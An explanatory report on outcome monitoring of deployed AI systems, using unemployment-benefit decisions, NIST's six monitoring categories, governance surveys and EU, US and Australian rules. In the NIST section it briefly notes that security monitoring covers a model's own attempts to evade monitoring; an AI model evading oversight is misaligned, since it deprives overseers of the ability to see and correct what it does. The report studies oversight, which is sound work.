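# How organisations monitor the outcomes of AI systems, beyond detecting intrusions

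## What outcome monitoring is and how it differs from intrusion detection

Outcome monitoring means measuring how the outputs and actions of an AI system in use affect people and operations. A hospital does this when its staff check whether the patients its software marked as high-risk later fell ill. In intrusion detection, a much older practice, security staff watch networks, accounts and software for signs that an unauthorised party has entered or is misusing access. An organisation can be very good at detecting intruders and still not know how often its AI system gives people the wrong answer. NIST (2007), the US standards institute, already called intrusion detection systems essential to security at nearly every organisation, a status that outcome monitoring does not have.

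Welfare benefits are a useful example because a wrong answer immediately costs someone money and US auditors have counted these errors for decades.

### One claim, from application to appeal

A hypothetical US state agency lets an AI model decide claims for unemployment insurance. Governments have used or proposed similar systems. In South Africa, automated checks of bank accounts and government databases have decided applications for a relief grant worth about $23 a month, and regulations of April 2022 treated many of those decisions as final, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*. A New Zealand bill of May 2026 would allow automated decisions on any benefit matter, according to *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026), a statement by the Green Party, which opposes the bill. Britain is testing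 a more limited system, in which a model picks claims for review and staff make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

An unemployment claim begins with the worker's account of how the job ended. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe the process in Colorado, where they built and tested a tool that drafts questions for claims staff. The agency notifies the employer, who can dispute the worker's account. An adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own, and writes to either side if the accounts conflict. This exchange can take weeks. The agency could store all the inputs to the decision: the worker's statement, the employer's reply, the wage record, the date each arrived and a note of anything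 missing. It has good reason to store them, because some wrong decisions start with errors or gaps in these inputs. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that Georgia's wage records were correct in only half of the paid claims that auditors checked.

The model produces an output from this input, such as "not eligible", with a confidence score and a draft reason. The agency could keep all of that, along with the model version and the instructions it ran on. Without the version number, nobody can tell afterwards whether a jump in denials came from a software update or from a different mix of claimants.

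An output becomes a decision when the agency acts on it, which happens automatically in the invented agency. Where an official has to sign off, the useful record is whether the official accepted, edited or rejected the output, and how long that took. The Colorado researchers logged the time in seconds and the extent of each edit.

If the decision is wrong, the harm starts when the letter arrives. O'Rourke describes a laid-off worker who has to pay the rent and feed a family during the appeal, even if the agency eventually reverses its decision. The agency knows whether it paid, how much and when. It could also record whether the worker kept filing weekly claims during the dispute, which matters because a worker who wins is paid only for the weeks they claimed. It would have to ask the worker whether they fell behind on rent.

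Finally, either side can appeal to an administrative law judge. The agency could record who appealed, the result, the reason for any reversal and how long the appeal took. Appeals provide corrections with little extra work, but the figures leave out people who give up. In South Africa, both applications and appeals were online-only, so the appeal statistics would omit claimants without internet access, however strong their cases.

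### Finding out whether the decision was right

Two organisations often share this chain. The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to customers. In Nevada, for example, Google is the developer of a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, and the state employment agency is the deployer. AP (2026) reported that the state was rolling out the tool in March 2026, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. Google knows the model, but the agency deals with the claimants and has the results of their cases.

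Nevada's contract with Google includes both security and performance terms. According to Hoodline's *Nevada lets Google's robot judge tackle jobless appeals backlog* (2026), which draws on The Nevada Independent, data must stay inside the continental United States and the state keeps the encryption keys. These terms guard against outsiders. The contract also requires a 90 percent success rate in reviewers' assessments of the tool. This is closer to measuring an outcome, but a reviewer's approval of a draft does not establish whether the worker was owed the money.

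To settle that, the agency needs ground truth: the correct answer or real result to check an AI decision against. Ground truth often arrives late or never. For unemployment claims, the US government produces it by investigating a sample of cases. Each state draws random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and investigators rebuild each case from the evidence. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* details the procedure. States sample 150 denials a year for each of three types: too little past earnings, the reason the job ended, and failure to meet continuing conditions such as looking for work. This is sampled review, in which someone fully checks a random selection of decisions instead of all of them.

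O'Rourke reports that between 11 and 13 percent of denials in 2023 were improper, depending on the type of denial. Among improper denials over past earnings, about 45 percent involved errors that the agency could not have detected even though it followed its normal procedure, and agencies had resolved only about 13 percent by the time the audit finished. These results are not specific to AI, but an AI model that took over this work and made the same mistakes would produce many silent failures, which set off no automatic alert and which people find through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

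Even this ground truth has gaps. Investigators had no claimant interview in 41 to 56 percent of sampled denials, depending on the type of denial, according to US Department of Labor figures for 2024. Investigators also examine only the issue on which the agency denied the claim. The programme keeps no record of the claimant's benefits after the sampled week, so it can establish that a denial was wrong but not what followed from it.

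Most AI deployers have nothing this thorough and use proxy measures, such as counts of complaints or overrides, which are easy to collect and stand in for the harm itself. NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, published Nevada's description of its tool, which lists equitable outcomes and consistent application of the law as aims. The achievement reported in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) is that the process became four times faster. Speed matters to someone waiting for money, but it is not evidence that the rulings are right.

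The Colorado trial shows how misleading proxies can be, because an agency with only a satisfaction survey and a before-and-after comparison would have judged the AI tool a success. Eight adjudicators worked on real past claims, some weeks with the tool and some weeks without, and all eight rated it very or somewhat useful. But when quality reviewers compared the resulting questionnaires without knowing how each was written, Magesh and colleagues found no significant preference for those that adjudicators wrote with the tool. Average drafting time fell by four seconds, well within chance. A comparison with the agency's historical questionnaires would also have made the tool look good, since reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54 percent of 90 comparisons and the historical questionnaires in 31 percent. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that the trial's adjudicators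 wrote unaided to the historical ones. The trial was small, with volunteers and hand-picked staff, and the tool may have helped the weaker question-writers.

A measurement that was good last year can also become outdated because of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make its decisions worse. When the pandemic closed Nevada's hotels and casinos, weekly benefit claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. A model trained on the earlier claims would suddenly have faced a different population. If the legislature then changed who qualifies, the same claim could require a different answer. The detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful change and when the organisation notices it. For benefits, this includes the time that appeals and audits take.

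### What intrusion detection looks for

Intrusion detection software collects records of activity and compares them with a standard. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) sorts the products by what they monitor: the network, wireless traffic, the overall behaviour of traffic, or a single machine. The 2007 text remains the final version because NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

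Intrusion detection systems differ in what they compare activity against. Signature-based detection looks for known bad patterns, such as the code of a familiar piece of malware. It is precise but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* describes anomaly detection, which flags departures from a model of "good" traffic and often uses machine learning. This can catch new attacks, but it raises false alarms when legitimate work changes. Organisations also write explicit access rules, such as which accounts may open which files, and the software reports violations. Some products block the activity they detect.

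At the benefits agency, a signature might catch malware in an email attachment. Anomaly detection might flag an account that downloads 40,000 claimant files at 3 a.m. An access rule would catch a clerk who opens a neighbour's file without a case to work on.

Now suppose that a routine update makes the model class people who quit to care for a sick relative as ordinary voluntary quits and deny them benefits, even though they can qualify. The model still runs under its usual account, reads the usual files and writes decisions in the usual format. There is no attack pattern to match, the traffic looks like last week's, and every access is within the rules, so the security team could have perfect tools and still receive no alert. Something like this happened in Michigan. Magesh and colleagues recount how a model that the state introduced in 2013 to find fraudulent unemployment claims led to false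 accusations against more than 20,000 people.

Security staff check whether anyone is doing something they are not authorised to do. Outcome monitoring tracks what happens to people when the system does what its operators have authorised. For the carers, that would mean comparing denial rates by reason for leaving before and after the update, following their appeals, and sending a random sample of their files for full review. The two practices sometimes overlap. If an attacker tampered with the model so that it denied valid claims, outcome monitoring might reveal the damage before the security team found the break-in, though it would not identify the attacker.

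### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

The fullest official attempt to sort out this territory is a document from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST AI 800-4, which appeared in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that period, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They divide it into six categories, which would look something like this at the benefits agency:

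| Category | What staff measure | At the benefits agency | Bearing on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of denials that full review finds wrong | Direct, given ground truth |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours offline, claims in the queue | Indirect: an outage delays payment |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including output quality and transparency | How often officials change the model's answer; whether claimants understand the letter | Direct in part |
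| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to steal files or manipulate the model | Only where an attack or misuse affects people or operations |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether each denial gives a reason and explains how to appeal | Partial: a correct procedure can end in a wrong answer |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Whether wrongful denials pile up in one group or region | Direct, and hard to measure |

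Security is one of the six rows, and NIST's version of it is already broader than intrusion detection because it includes misuse and a model's own attempts to evade monitoring. Functionality, human factors and large-scale impacts bear most directly on outcomes. However, functionality covers whether a system works "as intended", and a system can do that and still produce bad outcomes. South Africa's bank checks may have run as their designers meant them to, in which case a team that tested only whether the software matched its specification would have found no problem. Recipients of the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, though the totals don't show how many people no longer qualified and how many the checks wrongly turned away. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind those checks unconstitutional, and the government has appealed.

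NIST's scope is also narrower than outcome monitoring in one respect. Rao and colleagues cover only the measurement of the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out broader social and economic indicators. That scope includes a wrongful denial of a claim, but the unpaid rent that follows is at its edge or outside it, even though the rent is the outcome that matters to the claimant.

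The categories came from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal specialists, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216 participants, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of over 250, and its acknowledgements mention about 200 external experts. The team drafted categories from an initial 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised them after participants commented. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements from staff notes, because the sessions were not recorded.

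This is a reasonable way to find out what informed people worry about. It doesn't provide an estimate of how many organisations monitor outcomes or how well they do it, because the participants were invited or already interested. Still, it is suggestive that security took up a larger share of the published literature than of the workshop discussion, where participants talked relatively more about human factors. Best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology are "nascent", and participants named obstacles from cost to missing ground truth. NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, contrasts this fragmented state with cybersecurity, where continuous monitoring is not new.

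Other sources provide partial evidence. Surveys can show how many organisations report having a dedicated oversight team (staff assigned to check how deployed AI systems behave and what results they produce), but respondents may overstate what those teams do. Laws specify who must monitor, and audits show what particular organisations did. Incident reports prove that a type of harm occurs, but not how often, because failures that nobody notices are never recorded. Statistical research shows how quickly a problem can be detected at best, and field studies in hospitals compare monitoring results with what later happened to patients. Companies have published some of how they monitor language models and AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Many of these companies use automated judges, which are AI models that grade or flag what another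 AI system does. Researchers can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, though reviewers may be more alert in an experiment than at the end of a long shift.

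## Surveys of who is responsible for watching AI systems

The large business surveys of 2025 and 2026 do not show how many organisations monitor outcomes. They cover AI governance, meaning the policies, roles and controls an organisation uses to manage AI, and who is in charge of it. That person might write rules for staff chatbots, approve purchases and brief the board without ever checking whether an AI system's decisions were right. The surveys are therefore better evidence of who is responsible for AI than of whether anyone measures its results.

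### Which department is in charge

The most detailed figures on ownership come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of data on AI. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents all had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, and none were in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares their answers with the previous round and labels the two rounds 2024 and 2025:

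| Function with primary responsibility for AI governance | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security (including fraud and privacy) | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| Customer care | 2% | 1% |
| No function | 9% | 5% |

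Information security is the department most often responsible for watching AI systems, but its small lead over risk and compliance could be chance, since even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points. The six-point rise for risk and compliance is less likely to be chance. Customer care, the department most likely to hear from people hurt by a bad decision, is responsible at 1 percent of organisations.

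The highlights page of Stanford HAI's chapter states that AI-specific roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but the chart shows that the share of organisations with such a role in charge rose from 14 to 17 percent. An AI-specific role could also be just one person with a policy document, rather than a dedicated oversight team.

McKinsey also scored each organisation's "maturity" from 1 (it has developed basic practices) to 4 (a comprehensive programme is fully running). The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Organisations with a clear owner, particularly an AI-specific role or an internal audit and ethics team, averaged 2.6, and those without one averaged 1.8. McKinsey takes this as support for naming an owner. The comparison is weak evidence for that advice, though the advice may well be good. Governance is one of the five areas in the score, so an organisation without an owner probably loses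 points for that alone. Also, a company with money to spend on AI controls can afford to put someone in charge of them.

### How many people do the work

Job titles do not show how many people work on AI governance. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, asked senior managers at 351 organisations about this. Sixty-five organisations (18.5 percent) had a dedicated AI governance team of five or more people, and 69 (19.7 percent) had a team of two to four. Thirteen relied on one person, 56 shared the work across existing teams, and 24 had no dedicated resources. Another 57 respondents were not sure, and 67 gave no valid answer. The paper's text says that "over half of the organisations" had dedicated teams, but its own table supports this only if one excludes the invalid answers and counts a single person as a team.

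Many people in AI governance roles have little power. Only 58 organisations had a governance role that could approve or veto an AI system. The role was advisory in 113 organisations, limited to documentation or compliance in 56, and symbolic, according to respondents, in 39. If an advisory team at a benefits agency found that a model was wrongly denying claims, it would have to persuade someone else to stop the model.

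Frimpong and Botchey also asked about specific job titles. The closest to outcome monitoring is "algorithmic auditor". About 4 percent of organisations in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region had one, compared with 1 percent in North America and none elsewhere. That works out at eight of the 351 organisations.

These numbers probably make the average organisation look better staffed than it is. The researchers found their sample partly by searching company websites and job advertisements for phrases such as "responsible AI lead", then asked the people they invited to pass the survey on. Organisations that advertise such jobs are more likely to have them. But about 13 percent of the sample did not use AI and had no plans to within 18 months, and another 14 percent had only plans, which lowers the figures because some of those without staff had nothing to monitor yet. The preprint's figures are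 also not fully consistent. It describes the staffing table as covering only organisations with at least one formal governance role, but the table includes 284 organisations, and its later grouping of the same sample implies that no more than 220 had one. The team sizes are therefore only a rough indication.

### What people do when an AI system acts

In a 2026 poll, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and related occupations, asked how people at respondents' organisations oversee what AI does. More than 3,400 professionals responded. In the early results released in March (ISACA, 2026), 36 percent said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, 26 percent that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 percent that people step in only when something alerts them. Another 20 percent did not know. ISACA's *Most organisations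 cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026), which covers 681 European respondents, reports similar results, with 40 percent describing approval beforehand and 26 percent review afterwards.

Approval beforehand is a check on outputs, although it sounds like the strictest option. An official who signs off a denial letter does not see the appeal that overturns it three months later, unless someone sends the result back. Review afterwards is closer to outcome monitoring, though much depends on how the "selected" cases are chosen. Staff who pick cases that look odd will find some errors, but they need a random sample to work out an error rate. Waiting for alerts, as 11 percent do, misses silent failures, which by definition trigger none.

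The 20 percent who did not know are harder to interpret. They work in audit, governance, security and privacy, so one would expect them to know if anyone did. But in a large company the claims department could be reviewing its model's decisions every week without telling the IT auditors. The same share did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Of the rest, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent the chief information security officer (CISO).

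ISACA published the full results in May. According to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38 percent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 percent in 2025, while 30 percent had a limited policy and 25 percent had none. But a policy can exist without anyone measuring whether it works, and 39 percent of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system.

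ISACA has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI training and three new AI credentials, which it advertises in both announcements. It also chose the survey questions and decided which answers to put in the press releases. This is worth keeping in mind when reading the numbers, though it is no reason to think they are false.

### Why dedicated teams are rare

Stanford HAI's figures suggest that a lack of executive support is a fairly small part of the explanation, since only 14 percent of organisations named it as a main obstacle to responsible AI measures. Far more named gaps in knowledge and training (59 percent, up from 51), limited resources or budgets (48 percent) and uncertainty about regulation (41 percent). The share naming technical limitations rose from 32 to 38 percent.

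Smaller organisations have less money for responsible AI. Among those with under $1 billion in annual revenue, 80 percent expected to spend less than $5 million on it, and half of these expected to spend less than $1 million. The share expecting to spend less than $5 million fell to 59 percent for revenues of $1 billion to $10 billion, 44 percent for $10 billion to $30 billion, and 18 percent above $30 billion. In this top group, 41 percent expected to spend at least $25 million. These budgets also pay for lawyers and technical systems, so only part of the money goes to monitoring.

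The smaller budgets do not necessarily reflect less effort. A company with $500 million in revenue that puts $1 million into monitoring spends 0.2 percent of its revenue, while a $30 billion company that puts in $25 million spends less than 0.1 percent. Much of the cost of monitoring does not shrink with the company. To estimate an error rate with a given precision, a small insurer has to check roughly as many claims as a large one. Large and small US states likewise audit the same number of benefit denials.

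Several participants in NIST's 2025 workshops raised the cost of comprehensive monitoring. Rao and colleagues record concerns about the cost of keeping a person in the loop and about AI agents, whose long tasks are especially expensive to check. One participant said that either monitoring has to get cheap enough to be practical or companies have to be willing to pay more for it.

Small firms are also the ones these surveys describe worst. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) had 1,035 respondents from organisations with under $1 billion in revenue, a category that includes both companies with $900 million in sales and ten-person shops. In this group, 22 percent were scaling up AI agents, the same as a year earlier. Among larger organisations, the share rose from 27 to 40 percent. Smaller organisations therefore have fewer people to monitor AI agents, but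 so far they also have fewer agents.

Older data give figures for smaller organisations. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and Credo AI, a vendor of AI governance products, uses answers that the IAPP collected from more than 670 people in spring 2024. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees made up 5 percent of those working on AI governance and 20 percent of those not working on it. Given that 77 percent of the whole sample was working on it, this implies that fewer than half of the smallest organisations were, against more than nine in ten of those with over 80,000 employees. The figures are two and a half years old, and "working on AI governance" could mean many things, but the difference is large enough that it is probably real. Frimpong and Botchey's sample includes 43 organisations with fewer than 50 employees, but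 their staffing table does not show them separately.

Even an organisation with a budget may not find the right people. In the IAPP survey, 31 percent named a shortage of qualified AI professionals as a challenge, and only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no more AI governance staff in the following year. The job calls for an unusual combination of skills, since it needs someone who understands AI, has worked in risk or compliance, and can turn legislation into instructions that staff can follow. Monitoring outcomes also requires knowledge of the work itself, because someone who can't tell a valid unemployment claim from an invalid one can't tell whether the model classified it correctly. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that organisations without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

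Organisations that hire staff to monitor AI systems still have to decide what those staff should measure. In the IAPP survey, the most common complaint about reporting on AI governance was a lack of tangible metrics, cited by 61 percent of respondents.

When a deployer buys its AI system from a vendor, neither has complete information about it. Participants told NIST that they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data or how trustworthy those applications were. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the developer of a widely used model doesn't know how people are using it unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information on. Privacy promises to business customers can prevent that. In Nevada's unemployment appeals, Google and the state could each easily assume that the other was monitoring the system. AI also arrives as a new feature in software that an organisation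 already uses. The organisation is then unlikely to have appointed anyone to check it, because it never decided to adopt an AI system. Participants asked at what point such a feature becomes too minor to monitor.

Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should do the monitoring. NIST lists this as an open question, along with who has to fix a problem and, in one participant's words, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" When the legal, data and security departments each have a claim to part of the job, a harm that none of them monitors can go unnoticed.

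Incentives make this worse. Some participants said that customers would not pay extra for monitoring, and others said that developers and deployers face few requirements to worry about harm to outsiders, though some laws do impose such duties. Competition rewards an early launch. Reporting an incident brings legal and reputational risk and no obvious benefit. Bureaucracy is also an obstacle. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research.

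Who pays for a mistake also matters. An agency that wrongly denies a claim saves the payment unless the claimant appeals and wins. Companies seem more willing to track results that affect their own profits. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", which attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. These were twice as likely as others to have defined processes for measuring the impact of their AI projects. The survey was about financial returns, so "impact" presumably means impact on the business, but the finding suggests that some organisations can follow the results of an AI system when they have a reason to.

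These explanations are all plausible, and several came up in both the surveys and the workshops. But they are reasons given by interested people, and nobody has shown how many organisations would set up an oversight team if, for example, the cost halved.

### When the security department is in charge

If information security teams are the most common owners of AI governance, they may end up monitoring AI for the problems they already know how to find. They have access logs, alerting software and years of practice with intruders, and their managers judge them on breaches. They have plenty of data on logins but hardly any on outcomes such as who won an appeal. Rao and colleagues mention a related problem that workshop participants called the streetlight effect, after the tendency to search where the light is good.

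The figures in IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) fit this account. The security research firm and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs. Of their organisations, 31 percent logged and monitored prompts, 19 percent had defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read), and 16 percent did AI-specific red teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find weaknesses. Fifteen percent filtered the model's outputs or set limits on its responses. Prompt logs could help someone investigate wrongful denials, and output filters can stop some harmful answers, but none of the four controls measures an error rate.

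ISACA's most widely publicised result is that 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. The published results contain no matching figure for a system that is making bad decisions without having been attacked. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, recommended applying the foundations of good cybersecurity to AI, including detection mechanisms and incident response. This is sensible, but an agency that followed the advice could have an excellent response plan and nothing to trigger it when a routine update led to wrongful denials.

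None of these surveys tests whether security ownership causes the narrow focus, so the effect is an inference. IANS surveyed only security chiefs and asked them about security. To test the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar organisations where different departments are responsible for monitoring and count how many check decisions against real results, or follow organisations that moved the job from one department to another.

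In Stanford HAI's figures, 71 percent of organisations reported actively mitigating the risk of inaccuracy, up from 55 percent, while 61 percent reported mitigating cybersecurity risk. This is some evidence that security departments are not crowding out other concerns. However, the published figures are not broken down by type of owner, and security is in charge at only about a fifth of organisations. "Mitigating" inaccuracy could also mean testing before launch, or an on-screen note telling users to check the answer, rather than monitoring outcomes. Fewer organisations were mitigating other harms that involve no intruder, with 29 percent addressing autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems and 22 percent addressing problems of equity and fairness, down from 29 percent.

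McKinsey's maturity scores point slightly the other way, since organisations where AI-specific roles or audit and ethics teams were in charge had the highest averages. But the scores cover governance practices in general, so a high-scoring organisation may not follow up on its AI system's decisions.

### Oversight without a dedicated team

An organisation can monitor its AI systems without a dedicated team. The hypothetical benefits agency could have nobody with "AI" in their job title and still learn its model's error rate, because the federal audits of denials would count the model's mistakes in the same way as a human adjudicator's. In other organisations, line managers, quality reviewers or complaint handlers may do similar work, and they often know the subject better than a central AI team would. Vendors may also watch for drift in their own models. In Frimpong and Botchey's sample,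 56 organisations shared AI governance across teams, while 24 had no dedicated resources.

The IAPP and Credo AI describe how several large companies divide the work. Mastercard has a small core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists, which calls in specialists as needed and sends high-risk projects to a council of senior leaders. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS appoints "data stewards" in each business area and lets any employee join a group that tests AI systems for weaknesses. At Boston Consulting Group, specialists from engineering, security, legal and other teams record risks in a shared tool.

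These arrangements involve more people than the dedicated teams that survey respondents typically report, so counting teams would understate their extent. But most of the work the case studies describe happens before launch. Mastercard screens proposed projects, TELUS gathers test results before it releases a tool, and Boston Consulting Group follows a project from the first idea to delivery. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and none includes a figure for how often a system was wrong once in use.

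Shared oversight can easily miss harm that is gradual or thinly spread. An adjudicator who corrects two strange denials in a week will probably put them down to bad luck. If forty adjudicators each correct two, something has changed in the model, but only a person who adds up the corrections will notice. One analyst could do this in half a day a week, but it has to be somebody's job, and an organisation that relies on general vigilance may not have assigned it to anyone.

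Self-assessments do little to distinguish good informal oversight from no oversight. Frimpong and Botchey asked respondents to rate their organisation's AI governance maturity from 1 to 5, then grouped the organisations by their answers to this and other questions. The 72 organisations in the group with no formal roles rated themselves 2.94 on average. The 87 in the group that the researchers call "symbolic governance", a third of which had at least one formal role, averaged only 1.92. The first group's line managers may have been doing a decent job, or people who have started to look into AI governance may have a better idea of what their organisation lacks.

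A more useful survey would ask what share of AI decisions staff had checked against the real result in the past three months, and how many of those decisions were wrong. A survey of US hospitals came closer to this than the business surveys by asking whether staff had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and bias. For businesses in general, the closest question is McKinsey's about AI incidents, which Stanford HAI reports using a broad definition that includes injuries and rights violations. Eight percent of organisations reported an incident, the same share as the year before, while 87 percent reported none and 5 percent did not know. A company could have answered "none" whether its managers check a random sample of decisions every week or nobody has ever checked.

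## Legal duties to monitor and what auditors have found

Many legal duties cover only security, or require a report only after somebody has noticed harm, so they do not require an organisation to check its AI system's decisions. US state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, bind large developers of the most capable models, not ordinary deployers. A few rules do require organisations to look for bad results in systems that seem to be working.

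### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest duties of this kind. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category covering AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. The list also includes eligibility for public benefits, so the Act would cover an EU agency that used a model to decide unemployment claims.

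Article 26 of the 2024 Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and monitor its operation based on the instructions for use. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, writes those instructions. If the instructions focus on error messages and confidence scores, an agency could arguably comply without following up any denials. A deployer with reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

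The provider's duty in Article 72 is closer to outcome monitoring. A provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. But the deployer has the appeal results, and Article 26 requires it to pass on what it learns to the provider only "where relevant".

Under Article 73, a provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Wrongly denying benefits to people who left work to care for a relative might or might not qualify. In any case, the time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a failure the provider hasn't noticed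 can continue indefinitely without breaching it.

Most of this is not yet binding. The EU did adopt the postponement that the European Commission had proposed, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The legislators' reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The new timetable is:

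| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers Article 26 directly. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little effect yet, because they concern only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed.

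Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a company puts a hiring tool into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it unless its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. But a system's performance can drift even if its design stays the same, so the exemption may cover some of the systems that most need monitoring.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to monitor for bias. An agency needs to know claimants' ethnicity to find out whether wrongful denials are concentrated in one ethnic group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a lets deployers use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions such as deleting it afterwards. Under the article, this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

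### Rules for government agencies

US federal agencies already have a duty to monitor. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees them, issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven practices. One is ongoing monitoring, with periodic human review, to detect and reduce adverse impacts in the system's performance or security, so the duty covers harm whether or not an intruder caused it.

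According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers. The public can learn from these disclosures where an agency has skipped a practice, but not what the other agencies found when they monitored their systems.

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have supported the requirement. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Trump memo and its Biden predecessor to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. A weakness is that each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact. The memo also binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover the hypothetical state benefits agency.

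Australia's government standard is more specific about what to look for. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor for unintended consequences. This typically includes tracing how staff use the system's outputs, analysing data for recurring harms, and giving people ways to report problems and contest results, anonymously if necessary. Agencies should also look for missing data, for example by checking whether some demographic groups are not using the system. Such a check could have revealed people whom South Africa's online-only grant system left out.

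Security is a separate criterion in the Australian standard and includes tasks such as monitoring data access and suspicious activity. Agencies must also monitor drift, reliability and how well staff and the system work together. The standard recommends watching people use the system because surveys may miss problems. It does not specify how many decisions to check or what error rate is too high.

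### Bank models as an older example

In April 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve issued detailed guidance for banks that use statistical models, for example to predict which borrowers will default. OCC (2011) divided the checking of a model into an evaluation of its design, ongoing monitoring, and "outcomes analysis", which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

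In back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, the bank takes forecasts for a period that it did not use to build the model and checks whether the actual results fall within the expected range. If a model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If the prediction were right and borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95 percent of cases. With 260 defaults, staff would have to find out whether the model had left out something important. The real range is wider, since a recession affects many borrowers at once.

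Such a test takes at least a year to produce a result, so it detects problems late. The 2011 guidance therefore recommended "early warning" measures that begin soon after a model's launch. For instance, a bank might count borrowers who miss their first payment. The guidance cautioned that these measures do not replace back-testing.

The guidance also covered overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. The supervisors advised banks to count overrides, record the reasons for them and track how those cases turned out. If staff consistently did better than the model, the model probably needed revision. The supervisors also advised banks to have every model reviewed at least once a year, generally by people with no stake in the outcome and enough authority to challenge the developers.

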